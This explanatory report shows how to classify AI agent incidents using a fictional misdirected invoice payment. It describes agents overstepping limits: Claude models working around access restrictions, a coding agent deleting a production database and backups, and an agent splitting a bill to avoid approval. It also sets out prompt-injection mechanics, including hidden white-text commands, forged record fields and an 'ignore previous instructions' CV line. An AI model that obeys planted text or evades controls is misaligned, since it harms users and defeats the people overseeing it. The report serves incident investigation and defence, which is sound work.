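# Corrupted-Output and Control-Hijacking Errors in AI Agent Incidents

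## What can go wrong when an agent reads and acts

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions and carries them out for a user with tools. The tools are ordinary software that can search a mailbox, run commands on a computer or send money. People use agents to write programs, answer correspondence, make purchases and keep accounts. Unlike most chatbot mistakes, an agent's mistake may do damage without a person acting on it first.

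When an agent pays the wrong person or sends a file to a stranger, investigators usually start with two possible causes, which can look identical from the outside. The agent may have relied on something false, such as a wrong number or an invented fact. Or text it read, in an email or on a web page, may have taken control of its actions.

An agent's error counts as an incident only if harm follows. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in defining an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. A payment to the wrong account is harm to property,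 and a small example of this kind shows most of the difficulties.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its bills. The developer has given it standing instructions to pay invoices from known suppliers and to ask a person about anything above a set limit. An employee asks it to pay the new invoice from a supplier called Harrow Paper.

The program that surrounds the model combines the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the employee's request into one prompt, and sends it to the model. The model produces text, which is either an answer for the employee or a tool call. A tool call is a request to run a function, and it contains the tool's name and its arguments (the values to run it with). Here the first tool call is a request to search the mailbox for "Harrow Paper". The model cannot run anything itself, so the surrounding program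 decides whether to carry out the request. It runs the search, adds the result, including the full text of the invoice, to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. The model then produces a second tool call, to the payment tool, with an amount and an account number as arguments. The program adds the bank's confirmation to the prompt, and the model writes a closing message saying that it has paid the bill.

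*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The input a model receives at a given step is called its context: the developer's and user's instructions, the earlier steps, and the data that tools have returned. Each new prompt normally contains all of the previous one, so a sentence that enters with the second tool result is still there at the fortieth. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so the model's context at the moment of a harmful action may differ from the full transcript an investigator reads.

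### Commands and data in one stream

Each message in the context carries a label for its role. Bolin lists four roles for Codex, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own output). Agents commonly have a further label for tool results, which the model should treat as information and never obey. But as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the program flattens all of this into one string before the model processes it, so the labels are just more text. Models are trained to give the labels weight, but nothing forces them to do so.

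David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, states that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one), with no internal distinction between data and instructions. Databases had a related weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed by passing commands and values separately, so that a value can never run as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever get as complete a fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, with the caveat "if attainable", and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

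*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much role labels matter in practice by examining the internal activity of several models. The researchers wrapped identical passages in each of the role labels and trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, which label surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. Yet when the researchers labelled text that sounded like a user as tool output, the classifiers still mostly identified it as user text, which showed that style had overridden the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion of roles was weakest and 70% where it was strongest.

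In one test by Ye and colleagues, plain planted commands worked against most models no more than 2% of the time. But the researchers suspect that models resist largely because they have learned to recognize common attacks, which would help little against an unfamiliar one.

Indirect prompt injection is the general term for exploiting this weakness without direct access to the agent, by placing text in material it will read so that it departs from the user's task. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application for interview. When the model mistakes planted text for a command, as it does here, the attack is called instruction injection. Planted text can also pass for a trusted fact, such as the sender's name on an email, which *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats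 to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls data injection. The agent then continues with the right task but uses the attacker's data.

### Falsehoods with no attacker

Language models also make errors on their own. The best known is hallucination, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as producing plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

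They trace the habit to both stages of training. In the first stage a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and for some facts there is no pattern to learn: nothing in a person's name predicts the birthday. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. Take a test set, half of it valid statements and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort it. Then, roughly,

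error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting.

The exact version subtracts two correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it trained on was true.

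The second stage refines the model, often to reduce such errors. But most of the tests developers use to judge their models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know". A guess never lowers the score, so models that guess score higher. The examples come from models of spring 2025 and don't give an error rate for later ones. The argument about incentives applies wherever tests are still scored this way.

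An accounts agent can contradict an invoice even with the invoice in front of it, for example by copying a number wrongly. DeepSeek-V3 made the same kind of error when Kalai and colleagues asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, but the correct answer is one. Costa and colleagues, who study attacks, acknowledge that even when all the data is trustworthy, a model may misinterpret the user or make an unnecessary tool call, and the consequences can resemble those of an attack.

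### Two classes of error, and why the difference might matter

A *corrupted-output error* is an incident in which the harm comes from wrong content that a person or system relied on. Reliance is part of the definition because a false figure does no harm if nobody uses it. A *control-hijacking error* is an incident in which data the agent read determined its actions against the user's intent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "agent hijacking" more narrowly, for attacks that insert malicious instructions into the data. The wider definition also covers planted text that contains no instructions.

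Corrupted-output errors are defined by what carried the harm and control-hijacking errors by what determined the agent's actions, so a single incident could be both. The distinction is worth keeping only if an analyst would do something different after choosing one over the other.

Ezell and colleagues argue that different causes of an incident call for different fixes, made by different people. If the cause is a command planted in text the agent reads, the agent's developer might clean incoming text more thoroughly, and someone else might keep the agent away from websites known to carry malicious text. Neither measure would stop a model from miscounting letters.

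Warning signs may differ too. An attacker usually has to try several versions before one works, and David C suggests that a run of failed tool calls could reveal the attempt early. A misread digit gives no such warning. Repeating an attack also raises its chance of success. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times against an agent built on a model from October 2024, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Those rates are out of date, but the reason for the rise is general. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attacker can keep retrying until a run goes wrong.

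A failure's *blast radius* is the people, data and systems it can reach before it is stopped. David C's rule for a hijacked agent is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that rule, an accounts agent that can pay any supplier and read the whole mailbox has a blast radius far larger than one invoice. A copying slip usually damages only one payment, but it could do more damage if the model repeats it on every invoice with the same layout.

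Finally, the duty to report may depend on the type of error. If an outsider took control of a company's agent, the company may have had a security breach that it must report to authorities by a deadline, whereas an agent that misread a number may have caused only an accounting error that the company needs to resolve with its bank.

### The same payment, three ways

In the Harrow Paper example, the agent pays the invoiced £8,400 to an account ending in 4477, but the supplier's real account number ends in 4471. This could have happened in three ways.

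* **(a) A misread digit.** The invoice is genuine and shows the right account. The model copies the last digit wrongly into the payment call.
* **(b) A hidden command.** Someone has altered the invoice before it arrives. In white type on a white background, it now contains an instruction to send this payment to the account ending in 4477, and the model obeys.
* **(c) A forged field.** Someone has altered the invoice, but it contains no instruction. Its notes include a block headed "verified supplier details", laid out like an entry from the company's own records, with the account ending in 4477. The model takes the block for a real record and uses the number in it.

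The bank's record shows the same payer, amount, recipient and time in every case, and the agent's last tool call is also the same. Any difference between the cases lies earlier, in what the agent read and how it interpreted it.

A random slip would hardly ever send money to a thief's account, as it does in the example. More often, the bank would reject the account number, or the money would reach a bystander who might return it. In a real case, the owner of the receiving account would therefore be a strong clue to what went wrong, and the example deliberately removes that clue.

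Case (a) is a corrupted-output error and case (b) a control-hijacking error. Case (c) is harder to place because it meets both definitions. The content was wrong and the company relied on it, as in a corrupted-output error, and an attacker's data decided where the money went, as in a control-hijacking error. Yet the agent did exactly the job the employee had given it. Comparing the account number with the company's own supplier file before paying would have stopped all three payments, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the classification to choose repairs.

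### Harm that fits neither description

Now suppose the agent reads the invoice correctly and nobody has tampered with it, but the amount is above the limit at which the agent should ask a person. The agent splits the bill into two payments, each below the limit. The money reaches the right account and every number is accurate, but the agent has bypassed a control the company was relying on.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their own web-fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". According to its report, as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude "works around a restriction instead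 of stopping". Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it found to be minimal.

PocketOS handles reservations and payments for car rental companies. According to an article in the AI Incident Database (2026), its founder, Jer Crane, said that a coding agent had deleted the firm's production database and all its volume-level backups with a single call to the firm's infrastructure provider. "It took 9 seconds," he said. The article describes the deletion as the agent's chosen solution to a problem. The incident was eventually resolved with the provider's help.

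Most bad decisions involve a false belief. If that were enough to classify the deletion as a corrupted-output error, the class would include most bad decisions, and analysts would learn little about an incident by placing it there.

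## What software security and AI taxonomies already separate

Security engineers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. An attacker can change either the steps a program carries out or the values those steps work on. Engineers at first concentrated on protecting the steps, but later found that an attacker could often do just as much damage by changing only the values.

### Attacks on control flow and attacks on data

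Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps. When a program starts a subroutine, it saves a return address, which records where to resume afterwards. This address may be stored next to ordinary data, such as a name that a visitor has typed. If the programmer reserves space for 64 characters but forgets to check the length, a longer name spills into the neighbouring memory and can overwrite the return address. Control-flow hijacking occurs when the subroutine ends and the processor goes to the new address, which may point to code the attacker has supplied.

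*Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2005) uses the term "control data" for return addresses and similar pointers, which determine what the processor runs next. At the time, most attacks on a program's memory altered control data, and many defences protected nothing else. Chen and colleagues suspected that attackers preferred this method only because it was easier. Altering control data works on most programs that have a suitable bug and requires little knowledge of the program. To find out whether attackers had an alternative, the researchers tried to exploit known bugs in real server programs without altering control data.

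One target was WU-FTPD, a widely used file-transfer server. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker logs in as an ordinary user, Alice, whose user number is 109. The server keeps a copy of that number in memory.
2. A bug allows the attacker to overwrite the copy with 0, the number of the administrator account.
3. Alice requests a file. To set up the transfer, the server briefly takes on administrator privileges, then switches back to the stored user number. Since that number is now 0, it remains an administrator.
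4. Alice downloads the system's password file, adds an entry that makes her an administrator, and uploads it again.

The server ran only its own code throughout. Chen and colleagues built similar attacks on web, Telnet and SSH servers, and each gave the attacker the same privileges as a control-data attack on the same bug. A defence that checks only whether a program has left its normal path would not have detected them.

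In 2016 *Data-Oriented Programming*, by Hu, Shinde and colleagues, showed that such attacks can combine small operations in the victim's code into a program of the attacker's own. Until then, they had seemed able to do only a few simple things, such as changing one number or leaking one secret. In the paper's example, a server handles network messages in a loop. On each pass, the loop copies one value and adds another to a total. A bug lets each incoming message overwrite the addresses these operations use and the counter that ends the loop, so the attacker can choose what to copy, what to add and how often.

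Hu and colleagues proved that attacks of this kind can be Turing-complete, meaning they can perform any computation, given enough time and memory. Eight of the nine real programs they examined contained the pieces needed to simulate arbitrary computations, and the researchers confirmed a Turing-complete attack in two. One of their working attacks turned a server into a bot that took the attacker's commands without ever leaving the server's legitimate control flow. Nearly a decade later, Chong (2025) judged in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* that engineers had still not dealt adequately with the threat.

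An agent's control flow is the actions it takes and their order, and its data flow is the values passed into those actions. In all three cases of the Harrow Paper example, the control flow is a mailbox search followed by a payment. The hidden command in case (b) changes only the account number, so in software security (b) is a data-only attack. Under this report's definition it is still a control-hijacking error, because text in the invoice determined where the agent sent the money. A command to forward the mailbox to a stranger would have changed the control flow as well. An investigator therefore cannot rule out an attacker just because the agent made only the expected tool calls in the expected order.

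Chen and colleagues also predicted that once defences blocked control-data attacks, attackers would have a reason to learn non-control-data attacks. Similarly, as models get better at ignoring planted commands, attackers of AI agents could have more reason to plant false facts, as in the data injection attacks that Choi and colleagues describe.

Engineers can work out a conventional program's legitimate execution paths before it runs, and they know which parts of memory hold return addresses. An agent, however, usually chooses its next action as it runs, and any sentence in its context may affect the choice. Research on conventional software gives good reason to take data-only attacks seriously, but it doesn't define a boundary between control and data in an agent's context.

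### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need a memory bug. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging information, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

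Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to separate them. It was supposed to use the user's authority to write the debugging file, but had no way to specify this to the operating system. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm, and the diagnosis is the same either way.

An accounts agent can be a confused deputy too. The company gives it the authority to pay, and whoever writes the invoice can influence which account it pays. In cases (b) and (c), an outsider uses the company's authority through the agent, but in case (a) nobody does. Hardy's idea therefore groups the hidden command with the forged field and excludes the misread digit, whereas control flow doesn't distinguish the three.

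Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging file. An accounts agent could hold a permission to pay Harrow Paper at the account already on record, so it would never handle an account number. This would also prevent the misread-digit error, although that error is not a confused deputy problem.

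### Recording error and attack separately

After an incident, investigators have to describe what happened as well as the flaw that allowed it. Many use the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS), which Verizon developed and uses in its annual data breach reports. A VERIS record has separate fields for who acted, what they did, which assets they affected, and whether the harm was to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

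The scheme has seven kinds of action: malware, hacking, social engineering, misuse, physical action, error and environmental events. Error covers what people do wrongly or leave undone by accident, such as sending a document to the wrong person. Hacking covers deliberate attempts to get around a system's technical safeguards. One incident can include both, such as when an employee accidentally exposes a database and an outsider then breaks into it.

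Under VERIS, case (a) is an error, although software made it, and case (b) looks like hacking. Case (c) is harder to classify. A forged invoice that deceives a clerk counts as social engineering, which exploits people, but if the same invoice deceives a model, an analyst has to decide whether the attacker manipulated something like a person or defeated a technical safeguard. The agent that splits a large bill to avoid asking for approval comes closest to misuse, the use of granted privileges in ways the organisation did not intend, but the VERIS category is meant for misuse by people.

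Even so, VERIS is a useful precedent because it separates error from attack, lets an analyst record both for the same incident, and records the damage in a separate field.

### Two entries in the weakness catalogue

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw in software and hardware. A companion catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists individual flaws in particular products. Analysts map a CVE record to the CWE entry that best describes its root cause.

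Corrupted-output errors seem to correspond to MITRE's *CWE-1426*, which describes a product that uses generative AI without adequately checking whether the output meets its security, content or privacy policy. Control-hijacking errors seem to correspond to *CWE-1427*, which describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell users' input from the developer's directives.

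But these entries describe flaws in products, and one incident can involve both flaws. In case (b), the surrounding program put the invoice's text into the prompt without an effective barrier, which resembles CWE-1427. It then sent the payment without checking the account number, which resembles CWE-1426. In case (a), only the check was missing. Both cases involve unvalidated output, so an analyst who finds it still doesn't know whether there was an attack.

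In version 4.17 of the catalogue, from April 2025, MITRE discourages analysts from mapping real vulnerabilities to CWE-1426 because people often misinterpret the entry and it may change. MITRE instead recommends CWE-77 (command injection) for most prompt injection and CWE-94 (code injection) for cases where other software directly runs the model's output as code.

MITRE also compares many prompt injection vulnerabilities to second-order SQL injection. In that attack, someone stores a harmful value in a database, perhaps as a user name, and another part of the program later retrieves it and uses it unchecked in a database command. With a language model, the attacker's text goes into the model, and the harm occurs in whichever component receives the output. On this view, the weak point in the Harrow Paper example may be the payment tool, which accepts any account number the model supplies.

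A year later, in April 2026, CWE version 4.20 included MITRE's *CWE-1448*, a collection of AI-related weaknesses, but still discouraged the use of CWE-1426 and made the same recommendations. These date from July 2024, four months before MITRE published CWE-1427, which probably explains why they don't mention it. MITRE allows analysts to use CWE-1427, a more specific form of CWE-77, but cautions that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause, such as building prompts from third-party sources that the developer should not have trusted.

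According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), CWE version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with major changes to 1,179 entries, so anyone citing CWE-1426 should check its current mapping note. Version 5.0 also has a way to record that two weaknesses overlap.

Analysts use both entries, though not equally. In the GCVE vulnerability database, the page *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426, while CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 under CWE-1427, the latest from November 2026. These are reported flaws, which may never have harmed anyone. The labels can also mislead. One of the three CWE-1426 vulnerabilities is a flaw in Mattermost, a workplace messaging product, that let a logged-in user extract data through prompt injection. The product did not restrict which domains the model could request. The label describes this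 missing restriction, so a reader who sees only the label might not realise that exploiting the flaw involves an attack on the model.

Errors with no attacker are harder to place in the catalogue. CWE-1434 covers products whose model settings produce an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs. If the model misreads a digit despite sensible settings, the missing check may be the only flaw to record.

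### How AI taxonomies draw the lines

Several organisations have since written classifications specifically for AI. They disagree partly because they are sorting different things.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. The current edition (OWASP, 2026) draws on thousands of security incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) reports that prompt injection ranks first, excessive agency third, misinformation seventh and improper output handling tenth. Prompt injection is an attack, misinformation is a bad result, and improper output handling is a missing safeguard. A misread account number could count as misinformation because it is false, or as improper output handling because nothing checked it.

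The ranking is also a poor guide to the likely cause of an incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that prompt injection leads the list despite relatively few recorded incidents. SC Media attributes its rank partly to the effort that goes into preventing it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that misinformation ranked far higher in the incident record than in the final list. An analyst who took first place to mean "most frequent" would be too quick to suspect an attacker.

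OWASP has a separate list of risks for AI agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's first category, agent goal hijack, as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decision path. The hidden command fits this category well. The forged field is closer to memory and context poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* explains that this category includes planting false knowledge in the material an agent relies on. But the list also has a category for tool misuse, which may result from ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. That category depends on what the agent did, so it includes both attacks and accidents.

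*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a narrower subject. It classifies attacks, partly by the attacker's objective, such as disrupting a system, undermining its integrity or extracting private information. The hidden command and the forged field both undermine integrity. The misread digit is outside the scheme because it has no attacker. That is reasonable in a taxonomy of attacks, but an analyst has to establish that there was an attack before using it.

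Microsoft separates how an attacker affects an agent from what the attacker makes it pursue. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories to its 2025 version, which already included agent compromise. One is goal hijacking, in which instructions that seem to belong to the legitimate task redirect the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent. Rewriting the accounts agent's standing instructions would probably be agent compromise, while a line in one invoice that redirects one payment is closer to goal hijacking.

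This distinction could matter a good deal to an investigator because a compromised agent may mishandle every later task, while a hijacked goal may affect only the task in progress. Microsoft also added session context contamination, in which an adversary introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning without any single step triggering a safety control. The data need not contain a command, so this is the closest of the seven new categories to the forged field, though none of them covers an ordinary misreading.

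Cisco instead merged two categories. The first version of its framework separated prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to ignore its built-in restrictions. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the distinction was difficult to apply because the two kinds of attack share many techniques, and five researchers sorting the hardest examples would probably disagree. Forcing automated detectors to separate the two produced poorer labels and less reliable detection. The second version puts both under goal hijacking but still records the source of the input and the appropriate defences at a lower level.

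In the same update, Cisco introduced a new division between hijacked agents and agents that go wrong without any identifiable external instruction. The new category has three parts:

* **Excessive agency:** the agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval.
* **Goal drift:** the agent substitutes a different goal or adds work that nobody authorised.
* **Reward hacking:** the agent makes the task look successful, for example by getting around a check on its work.

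These are kinds of *unprompted harmful action*, which an agent takes without an adversary or planted content causing it. The accounts agent that splits a bill to stay below the approval limit would count as excessive agency. Cisco says it matters for attribution and defence whether an agent drifted or something pushed it, because the two call for different controls.

Cisco's wording is hard to apply when an investigator finds no external instruction, because there may have been none or nobody may have kept the document that contained it. The forged field is also hard to classify because it contains no instruction. Cisco counts a poisoned document as hijacking if it introduces a new direction, and it is debatable whether a new account number is one. The misread digit fits neither category, because the agent stayed within its authority and pursued the right goal.

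### Mechanism, outcome, or separate fields

These schemes reflect a disagreement about what a classification is for. One view is that analysts should classify errors by mechanism, because the right fix depends on the mechanism. Cisco makes this argument for separating drift from hijacking, and Ezell and colleagues make a similar one about the causes of incidents in general. In the Harrow Paper example, classifying by mechanism makes case (a) a copying error, case (b) instruction injection and case (c) data injection.

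The supplier-file check would stop all three payments whatever the mechanism, but it protects only account numbers. Someone who can put commands into invoices might next tell the agent to forward the company's mailbox, which the check would not prevent. An agent that miscopies digits is more likely to get an amount wrong next. Knowing the mechanism helps an investigator predict what else could go wrong, even when it doesn't change the immediate repair.

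Classifying by mechanism has drawbacks, however. Cisco's experience suggests that experts will disagree about the hardest cases. "Mechanism" can also mean either the attack or the weakness that let it work, and MITRE still finds it difficult to distinguish AI attacks from the underlying weaknesses. Prompt injection, for example, is an attack, and the weakness behind it might be the way a developer builds the prompt, an agent's excessive privileges, or a missing check on the agent's output. Developers repair the weakness, so a report that lists only "prompt injection" as the cause hasn't identified what to fix.

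The opposing view is that only the violated security property matters. On this view, a payment that reaches the wrong account is an integrity failure, however it happened. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this, since their data-only attacks were as severe as attacks on control flow. MITRE also argues that the distinction between control and data may not be as deep as AI researchers think, because most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. But MITRE doesn't classify by outcome alone. It keeps separate entries for command injection and missing authorisation, although both can lead to the same loss.

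An analyst who classifies incidents by outcome needs a precise statement of the property. In security theory, information-flow integrity means roughly that untrusted data must not influence trusted results. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks and described how it relates to information-flow integrity. A strict version of this property would be too broad for an accounts agent. Every invoice comes from outside the company, so even a correct payment to the account number on a genuine invoice would violate it.

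A more useful rule is that money may go only to accounts in the supplier file. All three payments break this rule, and the company can check for that without knowing why the agent chose the account number. The split bill breaks a different rule, that a person must approve any bill above the limit. Classification by outcome can therefore handle the split bill, which fits neither of the two classes of error. But it puts (a) and (b) in the same group, so it doesn't show that in (b) someone is tampering with invoices and may do it again.

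A third proposal, Safety Margins' *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, records cause, event and impact in separate fields. It was written for financial institutions and adapts this structure from operational risk management. The cause is the technical flaw or trigger, the event is what the agent did wrong, and the impact is the consequence for the business. An incident may have several causes and several impacts, but analysts must choose a single primary event to avoid counting the incident twice.

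Safety Margins objects to treating prompt injection as the risk itself, because that hides what the company is actually exposed to, an unauthorised payment or disclosure of data. Separating causes from events lets engineers take responsibility for the causes and business managers for the events. The company can also add up its losses from unauthorised payments even if each had a different technical cause. The table applies the three approaches to the invoice example.

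| What happened | By mechanism | By violated property | By cause, event and impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Misread digit | Copying error | Payment to an account not on file | Misreading; mistaken payment; £8,400 sent to the wrong account |
| (b) Hidden command | Instruction injection | Payment to an account not on file | Planted command; unauthorised execution; £8,400 sent to the wrong account |
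| (c) Forged field | Data injection | Payment to an account not on file | Forged record; external fraud or unauthorised execution; £8,400 sent to the wrong account |
| Bill split to avoid approval | Unprompted harmful action | Payment without the required approval | Agent's own choice; autonomous policy violation; a control bypassed, no money misdirected |

The separate fields keep information that each of the other approaches loses. They show that (a), (b) and (c) did the same damage and that only (b) and (c) involved an attacker. Cisco similarly keeps the record of an authorisation violation after an agent's action has been fully reversed, though a verified rollback may remove the label for a harmful outcome.

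Case (c) is still hard to place. In a worked example, Safety Margins classifies a refund as external fraud because a customer exploited weak identity checks and the agent paid through its legitimate access. The forged field could count as external fraud for much the same reason. But Safety Margins also applies "unauthorised execution" to any case where adversarial input redirects the agent's behaviour, and the forged field does that too.

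The fields are also less independent than they look. Safety Margins distinguishes unauthorised execution from autonomous policy violation by whether an adversary outside the company triggered the behaviour, so choosing the event requires knowing the cause. On the day of the Harrow Paper payment, the company could record the £8,400 and the wrong account number, but it could not choose the event with confidence until someone had examined the invoice and the agent's logs.

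## Classifying an incident from its logs

The bank's record of the Harrow Paper payment is the same in all three versions. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the invoice exactly as the model received it, a record of each step in the run, and a way to run the same steps again. Some of this material may exist for only a few weeks, so the investigator should collect it before settling on a theory.

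### Preserve the evidence

Ezell and colleagues ask developers, and the companies that deploy agents, for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools.

An activity log contains the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, such as a filter that screens incoming text. It should include the model's reasoning trace, the text many models write while working towards an answer or tool call. System documentation gives the exact model version, its settings, and recent changes to the model or the surrounding program. Access means being able to query the same model version again. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, what the tool returned, and its state before and after the run. For the Harrow Paper payment, that includes the supplier file as it was that day.

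Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. A company might learn of a misdirected payment only when the supplier sends a reminder, and a 30-day log could be gone by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it if someone needs to investigate, and setting longer periods where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when agents help with financial decisions or hold accounts that can make purchases.

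The company should save the original email and attachment, because a printout wouldn't show any white text. It should also copy the current configuration before repairing anything. Ezell and colleagues worked from public advisories when they studied EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. They could list plausible causes, but they couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden command for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would have needed the logs, the reasoning trace and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the patch.

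### What each record can test

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the program around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the job and cover how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent did the job. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. "Cognitive" here describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

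Each kind of factor is a hypothesis, and different records test different ones.

| Record | What it helps to test | Use in the Harrow Paper case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions, logs of the surrounding program, change logs | System factors | Did a filter or account check exist, and did it run? |
| User's request, text returned by tools, tool information | Contextual factors | What did the invoice contain, and what could the payment tool do? |
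| Reasoning trace, model's outputs and actions, timestamps | All three kinds | When did the number ending in 4477 first appear in the model's output? |
| Model version, settings, access to the model | All three kinds, mainly by reconstructing the incident | Does the same error happen again? |

A single incident usually involves several factors. In case (b), the hidden command is a contextual factor, the lack of an effective filter is a system factor, and the model following the command is a cognitive error. The misread digit in case (a) is also a cognitive error, so finding one isn't enough to classify an incident. Only the invoice in case (b) contains a planted command, but a model might ignore such a command and misread a digit in the same run. An investigator therefore has to establish both that a command was present and what effect it had, which the following four questions are meant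 to do.

### Did the agent act, or did a person act on its output?

If the agent had only drafted a note giving the account number and an employee had typed it into the bank's website, the incident would be a corrupted-output error, because the harm would have passed through a person who relied on wrong content. If the agent called the payment tool itself, the incident could still belong to either class.

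The employee's involvement doesn't rule out an attack, because a hidden command could have produced the wrong number in the note. The investigator should therefore go through the remaining questions in either case.

A logged approval can wrongly suggest that a person checked the agent's action. If an employee clicked "approve" on a screen that showed only the supplier's name and the amount, nobody checked the account number, and for classification purposes the agent acted alone. The investigator needs a record of what the screen displayed as well as the approval.

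### Where does the run first depart from the user's task?

It helps to write down the task before reading the run's logs. For Harrow Paper, the task is to pay the new invoice to the supplier's real account and ask a person about anything above the limit. The investigator can then compare each tool call and its arguments with that description.

The cause of an incident often comes earlier in the log than the last harmful action. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a planted demand for a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah places the cause at the decision, one step before the refund. An investigator who blamed the refund call might look for a fault in the payment software.

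Agents recover from some of their errors, so the earliest mistake in a log may also be the wrong one to use for classifying the incident. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the "first unrecoverable failure". Annotators mark every failure in a run, then choose the earliest one from which the agent never recovers. In one run, an agent failed to open a file with its web browser but recovered by switching to a file reader. It later invented a file path and never recovered, so the invented path is the first unrecoverable failure.

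Some failures have no identifiable step where the agent went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs by customer-service agents, looking for the earliest change to the database after which the correct result was no longer possible. They found such a change in only 66 runs (11%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. Incidents probably have an identifiable step more often than these runs did, because the harm usually comes from something the agent did. But if an agent harms a company by failing to pay a bill, the investigator may have to mark the point where it stopped as the failing step, and should record that this is a convention.

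In all three versions of the Harrow Paper case, the first visible departure is the wrong account number in the payment call. A reasoning trace might show the wrong number slightly earlier.

### What text had entered the context by then, and who could have written it?

Text that arrived after the departure can't have caused it. The investigator should reconstruct the exact prompt the model received at that step, then list each part with its source and everyone who could have changed it. In the Harrow Paper case, the parts are the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the employee's request and the search result. Outsiders could have written the invoice and the email it came in, as well as the tool descriptions if the company installed a tool from someone else.

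The logs need to include the invoice text as the program extracted it, because a person looking at the PDF would miss white text that the model may have received like any other text. The sender's address shows only who appears to have sent the email, because someone may have broken into the supplier's account.

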